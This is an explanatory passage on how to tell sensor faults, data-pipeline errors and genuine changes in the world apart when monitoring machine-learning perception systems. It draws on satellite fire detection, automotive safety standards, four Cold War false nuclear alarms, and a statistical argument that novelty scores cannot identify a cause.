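If an engineer averages many frames while the scene moves, the scene blurs into a fairly even background and the fixed pattern $F(p)$ remains. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) points out that averaging frames reduces random noise but not the fixed pattern. *Derivative Based Focal Plane Array Nonuniformity Correction* (2017) estimates the pattern from shifts of about one pixel, relying on the fact that the pattern is unrelated to the scene.

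Astronomers do this routinely. The WINTER telescope camera takes several exposures of the same field, pointing in a slightly different direction each time. *A data processing pipeline for the WINTER near-infrared surveyor* (2026) counts a pixel as bad if it lies more than three standard deviations from normal in every exposure, and about 10% of the detector's pixels fail that test. A further 1% or so are bad in only some exposures, apparently at random, so a fixed map of bad pixels can't include them.

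Fixed marks also show up in statistics. *A Pan-STARRS Search for Distant Planets* (2025) found that spurious detections piled up within a few pixels of the edges of the small cells that make up each detector. Excluding those edges reduced the active area by about 6% but removed a few tens of percent of the likely false detections. The equivalent for the missile classifier would be to plot a month of alarms on both a map of the Earth and the detector grid. If the alarms cluster around an oil field on the map, the oil field is probably causing them, whereas a cluster in one corner of the grid probably comes from the detector.

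The method has trouble when a satellite keeps its camera pointed at one region, because a gas flare then falls on the same pixels in every frame, just as a defect would. *A Median-Ratio Scene-Based Non-Uniformity Correction Method* averages each pixel over ten frames, takes the brightest and dimmest in each block of nine, and treats either as bad if it differs by at least 10% from the mean of the other seven. This test could mark a small, steady flare as bad pixels unless the camera moved. A lens spreads even a point of light over neighboring pixels, so a real source fades gradually at its edges, while a defective pixel does not. Bouwmans and colleagues describe a detection method that uses this difference to reject bright defective pixels.

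Some sensor faults produce artifacts that move with the scene. MODIS, an instrument on two NASA satellites launched in 1999 and 2002, has infrared detectors that share readout electronics, and signals leak from one detector into another, a fault called crosstalk. *MODIS Photovoltaic Thermal Emissive Bands Electronic Crosstalk Solution and Lessons Learned* (2026) reports that coastlines began to appear in channels meant to observe the atmosphere, where they hadn't been visible early in the mission. The leaked signal comes from a real coastline and moves across the detector as the coastline does, so an analyst who tested only for movement would mistake it for part of the scene.

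Crosstalk also caused slow drift of up to about 3 kelvin in the worst channel, and it increased steeply after each satellite went into an unplanned safe mode (a protective shutdown), in 2016 and 2022. In products derived from the measurements, the errors caused too many clouds to be classified as liquid and too few as ice. Engineers now estimate the size of the leaked signals from observations of the Moon and subtract them in software.

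### Faults in the pipeline

The pipeline processes the sensor's raw readings. Leest and colleagues describe failures in commercial systems, most of which have a counterpart in the satellite's ground station.

Lost data is the easiest fault to recognize because it leaves gaps, such as blanks after a processing job fails or an empty strip in an image after a transmission drops. Stale data is harder to spot, because a failed job can leave yesterday's table in place with values that look normal. In infrared video, every new frame contains different noise, so if two frames match exactly, the system has almost certainly delivered the same one twice.

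Parsing errors arise when a program misreads the format of its data. Leest and colleagues give the example of a parser that mishandles raw activity logs, so customers look less active than they are. An agreed format change can also cause parsing errors if one program adopts it and another doesn't. The satellite's software might then read the duration of a heat source as its brightness. Unit errors are similar, but the program reads the right field and applies the wrong scale.

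Mismatched preprocessing means that the live system prepares data differently from the training code. Suppose developers trained the missile classifier on images cropped to 32 by 32 pixels. If the live pipeline crops to 64 by 64 and shrinks the result to fit, every plume reaches the network at half its usual width and height. No component has broken, and each program may pass its own tests.

Test data can also enter a live feed. Exercises need realistic simulated attacks, and one that reaches the operational system without a label will look real. One Cold War false alarm began this way. The known-answer tests that catch a stuck classifier add to this risk because engineers must send stored launch data through the running system. Test data typically has no matching record at the sensor, and the same stored scenario may appear more than once.

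Several pipeline faults follow the same equations as sensor faults. A wrong brightness scale multiplies every reading by a constant, as lost sensitivity does. Skipping the background subtraction leaves an offset, and a stale frame acts like thousands of pixels getting stuck at once. Pipeline and sensor faults differ more often in timing and extent. Detectors usually age gradually and unevenly, while a software release changes every image at once, including images from other satellites that use the same software. Timing can still mislead, because MODIS crosstalk jumped without a software release, and a pipeline that keeps applying an old calibration table produces an error that grows as slowly as the detector ages.

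### Impossible values and plausible ones

Whichever link is at fault, the error is easier to detect if the corrupted values are impossible. Suppose the ground is at 17 °C, or 290 kelvin. If a pipeline delivers the number 17 to a program that expects kelvin, the ground will seem colder than any place on Earth, and a simple range check will catch the error. If the pipeline delivers Fahrenheit to a program that expects Celsius, the same ground will read 63 °C, which is hot but possible for desert sand in the afternoon. Both are unit errors in one line of code, but the second could go unnoticed for months.

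A range check needs only a lower and an upper limit. GOES-17's data files mark a pixel as out of range if its value falls outside those limits, and as having no value if the data is missing. In April 2019 NOAA added a flag for pixels recorded while the detectors were too warm. This flag depends on a thermometer in the instrument, so it can mark a pixel whose value looks normal.

Corrupted readings often look plausible. A stuck value can lie well inside the normal range. Borhani and colleagues note that many sensor faults cause no large deviation in any one sensor but break the usual relationships between sensors. A drift of 1.5 kelvin, as in one MODIS channel, would pass any sensible range check on a single image.

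Software can hide a gap in the data or create what looks like a sensor fault. A common repair for missing pixels is to fill them with the average of their neighbors, which replaces an obvious gap with believable ground and loses any plume that was there. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* describes an out-of-range reading that a system stores as a binary code and later decodes as an extreme number. The sensor correctly signaled that it couldn't measure the value, but the pipeline turned that signal into what looks like a sensor spike.

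Narrower limits would catch more corruption, but they would also reject a real launch brighter than anything in the archive.

### When the world itself has changed

Real change leaves the sensor and the pipeline as they were, and its traces depend on what has changed.

A new kind of object, such as a hypersonic glider, still obeys physics. A working sensor's optics should blur it like any other source, it should appear to move at a possible speed, and a second working sensor with a suitable view should be able to see it too. Repeated sightings should also resemble each other. A single odd reading may have none of these signs, which is one reason new objects are hard to recognize the first time.

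Known objects can appear under new conditions. Bouwmans and colleagues explain that infrared backgrounds are difficult because clouds have blurred edges and no fixed shape, water reflects and scatters light, vegetation changes, and cities are full of sharp geometric forms. They conclude that no existing algorithm seems able to handle all the main difficulties of small-target detection at once. Errors caused by an unfamiliar background often vary with the season, region or time of day.

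When events become more or less frequent, counts change more than individual images do. During a bad fire season, the satellite might record 15,000 heat sources a day instead of 10,000, though each fire looks like last year's. A batch of overheated pixels could raise the total by the same amount, but those false detections would always come from the same places on the detector, while the extra fires would be in dry forest.

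The correct label for a familiar input can also change. The equation at the start of this section has no term for the correct label, so if only the label changes, the distribution of inputs stays the same and gives no sign of the change. For example, a satellite may detect a steelworks and a forest fire in much the same way. NASA (2025) uses an experimental mask, built from the data of several satellites, to tag detections that probably come from industry or from natural sources other than burning vegetation. When a new plant opens on the edge of a forest, its heat looks no different from a fire on the first day, so telling them apart depends on outside knowledge.

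Real change can also set off fault detectors, and *The Perils of Detecting Measurement Faults in Environmental Monitoring Networks* (2019) investigates whether they flag real environmental events as faults. Jombo and colleagues, writing about industrial machinery, say that distinguishing sensor faults from real machine faults is the most significant challenge in their field. A high vibration reading in a factory may come from a loose sensor or from a bearing about to fail, and the two need different repairs.

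### When the world disables the sensor

Glare, ice and condensation are hard to assign to either group, because something in the world stops the sensor from measuring properly. One way to classify these cases is to imagine replacing the sensor, at the same place and moment, with another of the same type that fully meets its specification. If the replacement would give the same bad reading, the cause is the environment together with the limits of that type of sensor. If it would do better, the installed sensor has degraded, even if the weather caused the degradation.

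Glare is then mostly an environmental problem, since low sun would dazzle the replacement too. Ice on a lens counts as sensor degradation, because a clean lens would give a view of the road, though in freezing rain the replacement might ice over within minutes. Condensation inside a housing is also degradation, often because a seal has leaked. Particle hits over the South Atlantic are environmental, because they would affect any VIIRS instrument in that orbit, even though they look like typical sensor outliers. GOES-17 had a sensor fault, even though the sun triggered it, because its cooling system fell short of its designed capacity.

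Data labels don't necessarily follow these divisions. One fire product that NASA (2019) distributes gives the same low-confidence code to sun glint by day, which is real light, and to particle hits over the South Atlantic by night, which involve no light from the ground.

*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a report by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers Tesla's driver-assistance system, which relies on cameras alone. Software is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system didn't detect the poor visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the collision. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation, which covers an estimated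 2.4 million vehicles. Its follow-up request to Tesla describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common, which makes it hard to attribute the crashes to unusual conditions.

Tesla has also said that a "direct photon-counting" method eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If the method works on raw detector counts, as its name suggests, then the pipeline caused some of the apparent camera limit by discarding usable information when it made an image. But when a camera is saturated, every pixel is at its maximum value, and no later processing or retraining can recover the image of a car that was in front of it.

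### Malfunction or limit of the design?

The car industry divides safety problems differently. ISO 26262, a series of standards from the International Organization for Standardization, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. These malfunctions can be random hardware failures, such as a broken chip, or systematic ones, such as a software bug. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers hazards from systems that are free of such faults but not good enough for the situation. The standard calls these shortcomings functional insufficiencies and the circumstances that expose them triggering conditions. It explicitly includes systems that use machine learning.

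Satellite fire maps provide a good example of a functional insufficiency, though the standard applies only to road vehicles. In August 2018 the VIIRS instrument viewed the Holy Fire in California at a steep angle. NASA explains that because the hot plume was high above the ground, its heat appeared on the map outside the fire's actual perimeter. The heat was real and no part was broken, but the viewing angle put the detection in the wrong place.

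The main benefit of the division is that it makes clear that a system can be unsafe even when nothing in it has broken. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers departures from it. A developer who followed only that standard could verify every chip and program in a car without ever asking whether its cameras work in low sun. ISO 21448 requires developers to ask this, and it also covers the period after release, when field monitoring may reveal conditions that nobody tested.

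The division is less useful for locating a fault. A cracked detector and a unit error in the pipeline both come under ISO 26262, although they need different repairs. A gap in the network's training and a camera's inability to see through dust both come under ISO 21448. The boundary also depends on the specification. Ice on a lens at −10 °C is a malfunction if the manufacturer specified a heated lens that stays clear at that temperature, but a functional insufficiency if the specification never mentioned ice. The imaginary replacement sensor has the same weakness, because it must also meet a specification.

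The introduction to ISO 21448 acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, and its table of hazards puts the effects of weather under both standards. It defines fallback as the response of the driver or the automated driving system to either a failure or a functional insufficiency, and one of its examples is a sensor blocked by ice. Treating the two alike seems right for the first few seconds, when the car must slow down or hand over control whatever the cause. The cause matters afterward, when somebody has to decide what to change. In October 2025, ISO marked the 2022 edition for revision.

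### Matching the remedy to the cause

Leest and colleagues note that one shift may require engineers to reverse a pipeline change, while another may require them to retrain the model. Retraining in response to a sensor fault can improve results for a while, because the model adapts to the faulty readings, but the model becomes wrong again when someone repairs the sensor. Recalibrating a working sensor because the world has changed is worse, since it corrupts correct measurements for every other program that uses them.

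The table gives the typical trace for each cause and the remedy that fits it. The traces are clues, and most have exceptions.

| Cause | Typical trace | Proper remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor: outlier or spike | Brief and isolated; no match in other sensors | Reject it if other evidence agrees; inspect the sensor if it recurs |
| Sensor: stuck, dead or overheated pixels | Marks at fixed detector positions while the scene moves | Map and mask the pixels; update the map regularly |
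| Sensor: high noise or saturation | Grain, stripes or maximum readings, often linked to detector temperature | Flag the affected data; restore cooling or use another sensor |
| Sensor: drift, lost gain or crosstalk | Slow change in known sources; ghosts from other channels | Recalibrate or correct the signal; replace the sensor if that fails |
| Pipeline: lost or stale data | Blanks, or frames identical to the last digit | Restore the feed; withhold labels until fresh data arrives |
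| Pipeline: parsing, unit or preprocessing error | Sudden change across many images, often after a release; raw readings normal | Reverse or correct the software change; process the raw data again |
| Pipeline: test data in the live feed | Realistic events with no record at the sensor | Remove the data; separate and label test traffic |
| World: new kind of object | Repeated, physically consistent sightings in working sensors | Send cases to people; collect examples, add a class and retrain |
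| World: known objects in new conditions | Errors concentrated in a season, region or background | Restrict use; collect labeled examples and retrain |
| World: changed frequencies | Different counts, with familiar individual images | Adjust probabilities and alarm thresholds to the new rates |
| World: familiar appearance, new meaning | None in the inputs | Get outside information; correct the labels and retrain |
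| Borderline: glare or airborne dust | Lost contrast or saturation that follows the sun or weather | Warn and hand over; add another type of sensor or redesign |
| Borderline: ice or condensation | Blur or blockage that stays on the lens as the scene moves | Clean, heat or reseal the sensor; withhold labels meanwhile |

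## Where did the fault lie in four false nuclear warnings?

In 1960, 1979, 1980 and 1983, American or Soviet early-warning systems reported missile attacks that weren't happening. The causes lay at different points between the outside world and the operators' displays. None of these systems used a neural network, but each depended on sensors and input pipelines and had a computer that separated threats from everything else, much as the missile classifier would.

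### The moon over Greenland, October 1960

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System was a chain of huge radars facing the Soviet Union across the Arctic. Its first site, at Thule in Greenland, had been operating for only a few days when the moon set off an alarm. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Defense Command history, each search radar sent out two fans of radio pulses, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A missile would cross both, and a computer would estimate its path and point of impact.

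On October 5 the radars detected strong echoes from the rising moon, and a level-five alarm, the highest at the time, appeared at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command in Colorado. According to Ray, the echoes appeared first in the lower fan and 20 minutes later in the upper one. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, mentions only one fan. In both histories, the computer predicted no impact points and NORAD treated the alarm as false.

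Engineers had designed the radars for targets up to about 4,600 kilometers away, whose echoes return within about 0.03 seconds. An echo from the moon takes much longer:

$$t = \frac{2d}{c} \approx \frac{2 \times 384{,}000\ \text{km}}{300{,}000\ \text{km/s}} \approx 2.6\ \text{s}$$

By then the radar has sent more pulses, so a late echo of an old pulse can look like a prompt echo of a new one. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* reported that the echoes looked exactly like those of much nearer missiles. In the memoir *BMEWS*, McManus (1996), a radar technician at Thule, recalls that the angles, speeds and frequency shifts did not fit a real threat, but that there were so many echoes that they overwhelmed the computer. Both accounts could be right, because a single late echo looks like any other, while a long series shows something climbing far too slowly for a missile. Ray puts a Soviet missile's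 whole flight at 33 to 46 minutes, so it would hardly spend 20 minutes between two fans 3.5 degrees apart.

It isn't clear how long the diagnosis took. In Time's version, Brainerd Holmes, who had managed the project, worked out the answer at home from a description over the telephone. McManus writes of several hours, during which the doors of NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain complex stayed locked, but that complex didn't open until 1966. The official histories give no figure. In *The Moon and Nuclear War*, Wright (2015) repeats the claim that the warning came with 99.9 percent certainty, but the official histories don't mention it.

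The fix was what McManus calls a "Moon Gater", which changed the receivers' frequency every second and a half when the moon was due to rise. By the time an echo returned from the moon, the receivers had moved to another frequency.

Nothing at Thule had broken. The moon reflected the radar's pulses, and the receivers measured the reflections correctly. A replacement radar of the same type would have done the same, so the environment had exposed a limit of the design. The Air Force's 1957 requirements, as Ray summarizes them, were that the system reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, with no mention of the moon. The omission is understandable, since the Pentagon's research and engineering office noted that any radar echo from the moon had been remarkable only a few years earlier (DDR&E, 1961).

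### Exercise data on live displays, November 1979

On November 9, 1979, displays at NORAD, the Pentagon's command center and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled U.S. bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack, although the sensors had detected no attack. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, test data had entered the computers that were processing live warnings. The fault was in the pipeline after the sensors, so inspecting the satellites and radars could not have found it.

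Press reports two days later blamed a staff member for loading the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls that account a distortion. Software that simulated an attack was running as a test of NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could replicate the precise failure.

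NORAD didn't need to know that path to fix the problem. It built a separate $16 million test facility with computers equivalent to the live system's, so tests no longer had to run on the live system.

The Soviet Union had similar incidents. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a demonstration for a visiting party official in January 1978, when a radar commander ran the operational computer in training mode without telling his superiors. Every higher command center received a warning of a simulated attack from China, and the early-warning army canceled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. In March 1979, a Soviet system processed a stored calibration trajectory of an American missile as if it were real.

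### The circuit that inserted 2s, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the rest from declassified documents. The SAC display cleared and then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, followed by 220 intercontinental ones that had supposedly already landed. Meanwhile, the satellites and radars detected no attack, and the displays fed directly by some of those sensors showed none.

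The false numbers came from a line test. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that NORAD continually sent messages to the other command posts to confirm that the circuits worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. A faulty integrated circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, and the errors varied from one command post to another. The circuit was in a multiplexer, which put the results of NORAD's analysis into message form after the main computer had produced them. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so its staff couldn't see the 2s.

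The fault therefore lay at the output stage. Even if a classifier had done NORAD's analysis that night and labeled every input correctly, SAC would still have seen 2,020 missiles.

To find the source, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration as on June 3 and waited. The error came back on June 6 and set off a second alert. Investigators then narrowed the search to one chip, a type 74175. Some of its pins had tarnished, but tests by several laboratories ruled out tarnish as the cause. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD couldn't get the suspected circuit to fail again.

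Podvig points out that a chip that inserts 2s also doesn't explain the 9,000 missiles that one display showed for a few seconds on May 28, or the six that another showed on June 6. If the equipment stored each digit as four bits, one wrong bit would turn 0 (0000) into 2 (0010), but 6 (0110) would need two wrong bits and 9 (1001) would need a different two. This coding is only a guess, but it suggests that either the chip could fail in more than one way or something else was also wrong.

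GAO attributed the June alarms less to the chip than to insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. That explanation better identifies what needed fixing, because chips will always fail occasionally. NORAD added a program to compare each outgoing message with the data it came from, installed a display of outgoing messages, and changed the line test to a format without missile counts.

### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

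On the night of September 26, 1983, a computer at the Soviet satellite-warning center near Moscow reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more and raised the alarm to "missile attack". *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) gives the total as five. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. They could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which didn't confirm a launch.

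The evidence about the cause is thinner than for the American cases. Podvig warns that documents on Soviet accidents are virtually nonexistent and that most information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. For the official finding, he cites a 1993 article in a Russian military history journal, which reported a high-level commission's conclusion that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. Shipler (2022) writes that investigators attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off clouds, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes a system that mistook reflected sunlight for missile flames. None of these accounts gives the length of the investigation. The crew's first assessment took minutes, but it established only that the alarm was false.

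The two explanations are compatible but locate the fault in different places. The sunlight was part of the environment, and the sensor presumably measured it correctly. The error came when software turned that measurement into a launch report. The fault could lie in a pipeline step such as background subtraction, or in the decision rule, which corresponds to the model. The public record doesn't settle which. In either case, the crew checked for something broken, and that check would have missed software that worked as its programmers intended but couldn't process that light correctly.

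### Would a novelty detector have raised a flag?

The answers here are inferences, because nobody ran a novelty detector during these incidents and the data that reached the computers aren't public. The answers assume a hypothetical detector that scored the data entering the threat-assessment computer by their distance from the nearest training example.

In 1960 it would very probably have flagged the flood of echoes from the moon, which took 20 minutes to climb a few degrees and so would have differed greatly from any simulated missile track. But the flag wouldn't have shown that the moon was the source. Ray records that false alarms soon followed from vehicles near the antennas, from signal generators that technicians used for maintenance, and from satellites and their fragments. Any of these could also have scored high. The moon's score would also have depended on when the developers collected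 their data, because the same echoes would have looked ordinary once the data included a few moonrises.

For the 1979 warning, the answer depends on where the training examples came from. No country had launched a mass missile attack on the United States, so developers would have had to train a classifier on simulations for it to recognize one. Exercise data would then have resembled the training data. If the training set had included the same scenario, its distance from the nearest example would have been 0, the lowest possible score. A detector trained only on live peacetime data would probably have flagged the simulated attack as unfamiliar, but it would have flagged a real attack for the same reason.

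In 1980 a detector on the input would probably have raised no alarm, because the input was normal. An engineer who trusted the detector could have taken this as a clue that the fault was somewhere after the input, since the display showed 2,020 missiles while the sensor data was ordinary. But the engineer couldn't have told from this that the fault was in the multiplexer. A second detector on the outgoing messages would easily have flagged the 2s after months of zeros, but it would also have flagged the first genuine warning.

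The 1983 alarm is the hardest to judge. If the detector had used the same measurements as the launch algorithm, the reflections might have scored low, since they resembled a launch closely enough to trigger the algorithm. A detector that compared whole images might have flagged the lighting. The system formally entered service in December 1982, so this was its first autumn on duty, and its archive may have contained few scenes with the sun at that angle, although test data from development, which began in the early 1970s, may have included some. Even with a high score, the operators would not have known whether they were seeing only unusual light or a real launch in unusual light.

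### What four cases cannot show

These incidents are famous because they caused alarm and somebody published an explanation, so they can't show how often each kind of fault occurs. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences among the American command posts from January 1979 through June 1980, all of which followed either a real physical signal or a change in the sensors' setup. NORAD estimated that computers and communications equipment sent out false information only two or three times a year, although it had kept no records of such errors before June 1980. These rarer faults account for two of the four cases here.

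A different selection of warnings would give a different impression of where the fault lay. In the same 18 months, four events led to a threat assessment conference, the more serious level that brought in senior commanders. Two were the alarms of November 1979 and June 3, 1980. In the other two, which few people have heard of, the sensors had detected real objects: a rocket body falling out of orbit, and four missiles that a Soviet crew launched for training, one of which seemed to be heading toward the United States.

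None of the four false warnings involved a degraded sensor, but this isn't evidence that degradation is rare or harmless. A detector that has lost sensitivity is more likely to miss a launch than to report a false one. A missed launch raises no alarm to investigate, so records of false alarms are a poor place to look for this kind of failure.

The record of false alarms is incomplete. GAO later found that false events at NORAD had continued despite the repairs. The National Security Archive, citing the nuclear-command specialist Bruce Blair, reports failures after 1980 that didn't lead to an alert, and researchers have studied those much less.

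## Why can a novelty score not name the cause?

A novelty detector at Thule in 1960 would probably have flagged the radar echoes from the moon, but a faulty receiver or a new kind of missile could have produced the same high score. Better engineering can only partly solve this problem, because different causes can produce the same input. Even when the inputs differ, a single score discards most of the differences.

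### Different causes, identical input

It helps to give the sensor's condition its own symbol. Let $e$ be the state of the world and $a$ the state of the sensor, including its sensitivity, its temperature and any dirt on the lens. The measurement $g$ turns these into a raw reading, and the pipeline $h$ turns the reading into the model's input:

$$x = h(g(e, a))$$

(The first section's version of this equation used $g$ for the pipeline.) A change in $e$, $a$ or $h$ can change $x$, but the classifier and a detector that monitors its inputs both receive only $x$.

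Take the earlier example of a plume whose brightness above the background falls from 180 to 162 when the detector loses a tenth of its sensitivity. Two other causes could produce the same value:

- The detector is healthy, but a software update multiplies every value by 0.9, and $0.9 \times 180 = 162$.
- The sensor and pipeline are fine, but a new type of rocket burns cooler. Its plume reads 182 against ground that reads 20, and $182 - 20 = 162$.

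If the same thing happens at every pixel of the plume, the three images are identical. Every novelty detector will give them the same score, and a human expert who saw only the image couldn't tell them apart either. In general, if $u$ is the plume's true brightness above the background, $\beta$ the sensor's gain and $\kappa$ the pipeline's scale, then

$$x = \kappa \beta u$$

This single equation has three unknowns, so it cannot identify the cause. Two faults can even cancel. A gain of 0.9 and a scale of 1.11 multiply to 0.999, which leaves the result at almost exactly 180.

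The same ambiguity appears in researchers' test data. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, added random noise to images to represent either low light or electrical noise in the sensor. The altered images are the same in both cases, even though low light comes from the environment and electrical noise from the sensor. Most studies of shifted inputs have altered test images in this way, according to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024). Such studies can show that a detector reacts to noise, but not that it can identify the source. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, avoided the problem by taking new pictures with a real camera and controlling its settings and surroundings.

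The standard categories of shift don't separate the causes either. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list several causes of covariate shift, including a camera that produces blurred images, a software module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit, and more rain or fog than the designers expected. Even if a method recognized covariate shift perfectly, engineers would still not know from its output whether to repair a camera, correct a program or collect training images of fog.

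### How often must a test be wrong?

More often, two causes produce inputs that overlap without being identical. Suppose engineers know that one of two causes is at work. Inputs follow the distribution $P_0$ under one cause and $P_1$ under the other. A test $\psi$ is any rule that takes an input and answers 0 or 1, naming one of the causes. It can be wrong in two ways, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) proves in this form, gives a lower limit for the sum of the two error probabilities:

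$$P_0(\psi = 1) + P_1(\psi = 0) \;\ge\; 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

TV is the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x \left| P_0(x) - P_1(x) \right|$$

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no input can occur under both. Some test always reaches the limit, so the limit is the best anyone can do with the input alone.

Here is an invented example with only three kinds of image:

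| Image | Frequency under a sensor fault | Frequency under a pipeline fault | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim, with stripes | 60% | 10% | 5 |
| Dim, without stripes | 30% | 80% | 5 |
| Ordinary | 10% | 10% | 0.5 |

The distance is $\frac{1}{2}(0.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.5$, so the two error probabilities must add up to at least 0.5. The rule "name the sensor if there are stripes" reaches this minimum, because it is wrong 40% of the time under a sensor fault and 10% of the time under a pipeline fault.

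Now suppose the test receives only the score. Under either fault, the score is 5 with probability 90% and 0.5 with probability 10%. The distance between the two distributions falls to 0, so the test's error probabilities add up to at least 1, which is no better than tossing a coin or always naming the sensor.

Scoring can never increase the distance. Any rule applied to a score computed from $x$ is also a rule applied to $x$, so the best rule for $x$ is at least as good as the best rule for the score. This is a case of the data processing inequality.

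A novelty score measures how far an input is from normal data, and different faults can move an input the same distance. The ratio $P_1(x)/P_0(x)$ for two particular causes is also a single number, and it would support the best possible test between them, but engineers could compute it only if they knew what inputs each fault produces.

Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*. If different inputs can share a score, as happens with every practical detector, then at least two new input distributions produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the normal data. These two distributions differ from each other and from the normal data. The proof makes some inputs more common and others with the same score rarer. In the table above, this would mean moving probability from striped to unstriped images. No test on the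 score alone can detect the change, however many images it receives.

The result proves that such distributions exist, but not that any real sensor fault matches any real rocket in this way. How closely real causes match is an empirical question, although Jaziri and colleagues found that scores for very different kinds of unfamiliar images overlapped heavily.

### What does a flag do to the odds?

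Real monitoring also has to consider that some causes are more common than others, and that often nothing is wrong. Suppose the detector raises a daily flag when unusually many images score high. Engineers estimate that on a given day the probability of a sensor fault is 0.01, of a pipeline fault 0.005, of environmental novelty 0.001, and of none of these 0.984. Any of the three causes raises the flag with probability 0.9, and on a normal day the probability of a flag is 0.01. (All these numbers are invented.) The total probability of a flag is

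$$0.9 \times (0.01 + 0.005 + 0.001) + 0.01 \times 0.984 = 0.02424$$

Bayes' rule gives each cause its share of that total. For the sensor fault it is $0.009 / 0.02424$, or about 37%.

| Cause | Before the flag | After the flag | After a second sensor also flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | 1% | 37% | 28% |
| Pipeline fault | 0.5% | 19% | 14% |
| Environmental novelty | 0.1% | 4% | 53% |
| None | 98.4% | 41% | 6% |

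(The last two columns add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The flag is good evidence that something has changed, because it raises the probability from 1.6% to 59%. But the odds among the three causes stay at 10 to 5 to 1, because the flag is equally likely under each. More flags of the same kind don't help distinguish the causes. If the cause persists and the detector flags again the next day, independently of the first flag, the probability that something has changed exceeds 99%, but the odds among the causes are still 10 to 5 to 1.

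Any preference among the causes therefore comes from what the engineers believed before the flag. If intelligence analysts report that a new rocket is about to fly, and the engineers raise their prior probability of novelty to 0.01, then after the same flag the probability that novelty is the cause is 28% instead of 4%.

Real detectors are more sensitive to some causes than others, so a flag may shift the odds between them somewhat. But with the original estimates, novelty becomes more likely than a sensor fault only if the detector misses more than 90% of sensor faults.

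The last column adds a second satellite with its own sensor and pipeline. It observes the same event, so it flags with probability 0.95 under novelty. It flags with probability 0.05 under either fault in the first system and 0.01 otherwise. Given the cause, its flags are independent of the first detector's. A flag from the second satellite is 19 times as likely under novelty as under a sensor fault, so it raises the odds of novelty against a sensor fault from 1:10 to almost 2:1. If the second satellite doesn't flag, novelty's share falls to about 0.2%. Either way, a sensor fault remains twice as likely as a pipeline fault, because the second satellite is equally likely to flag under both.

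The independence matters because a fault in a pipeline shared by both satellites would probably set off both detectors. With 0.9 in place of 0.05 for a pipeline fault, the pipeline would account for 74% of double flags and novelty for only 16%.

In *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*, Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026) recommend choosing the next observation so that the remaining explanations predict different results. Novelty and a sensor fault predict different results from the second satellite, but either could produce another flag from the original detector. In one of their thought experiments, a model's error rate climbs after someone replaces a sensor. The model seems to be failing until recalibration reveals a constant offset in the new sensor, and correcting it restores the old error rate. Their framework is untested, but it sensibly allows "non-determined"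 as an answer, which is still the right log entry with novelty at 53%.

None of these percentages is the probability of a wrong label. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) give an example in which doubling the brightness of test images lowered a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so it still labelled most of the altered images correctly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) repeats their conclusion that novelty detection is at best a rough proxy for the model's errors.

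### Causes that leave the score unchanged

The worked example assumed that every cause usually raises a flag, but some causes can't affect the score. If a bit flips in the stored weights, $\theta$ changes but $x$ doesn't, so a detector that compares raw inputs with training data gives the same score as before, even if the classifier is now wrong about nearly everything. A fault after the model, like the multiplexer's in 1980, also leaves $x$ and therefore the score unchanged.

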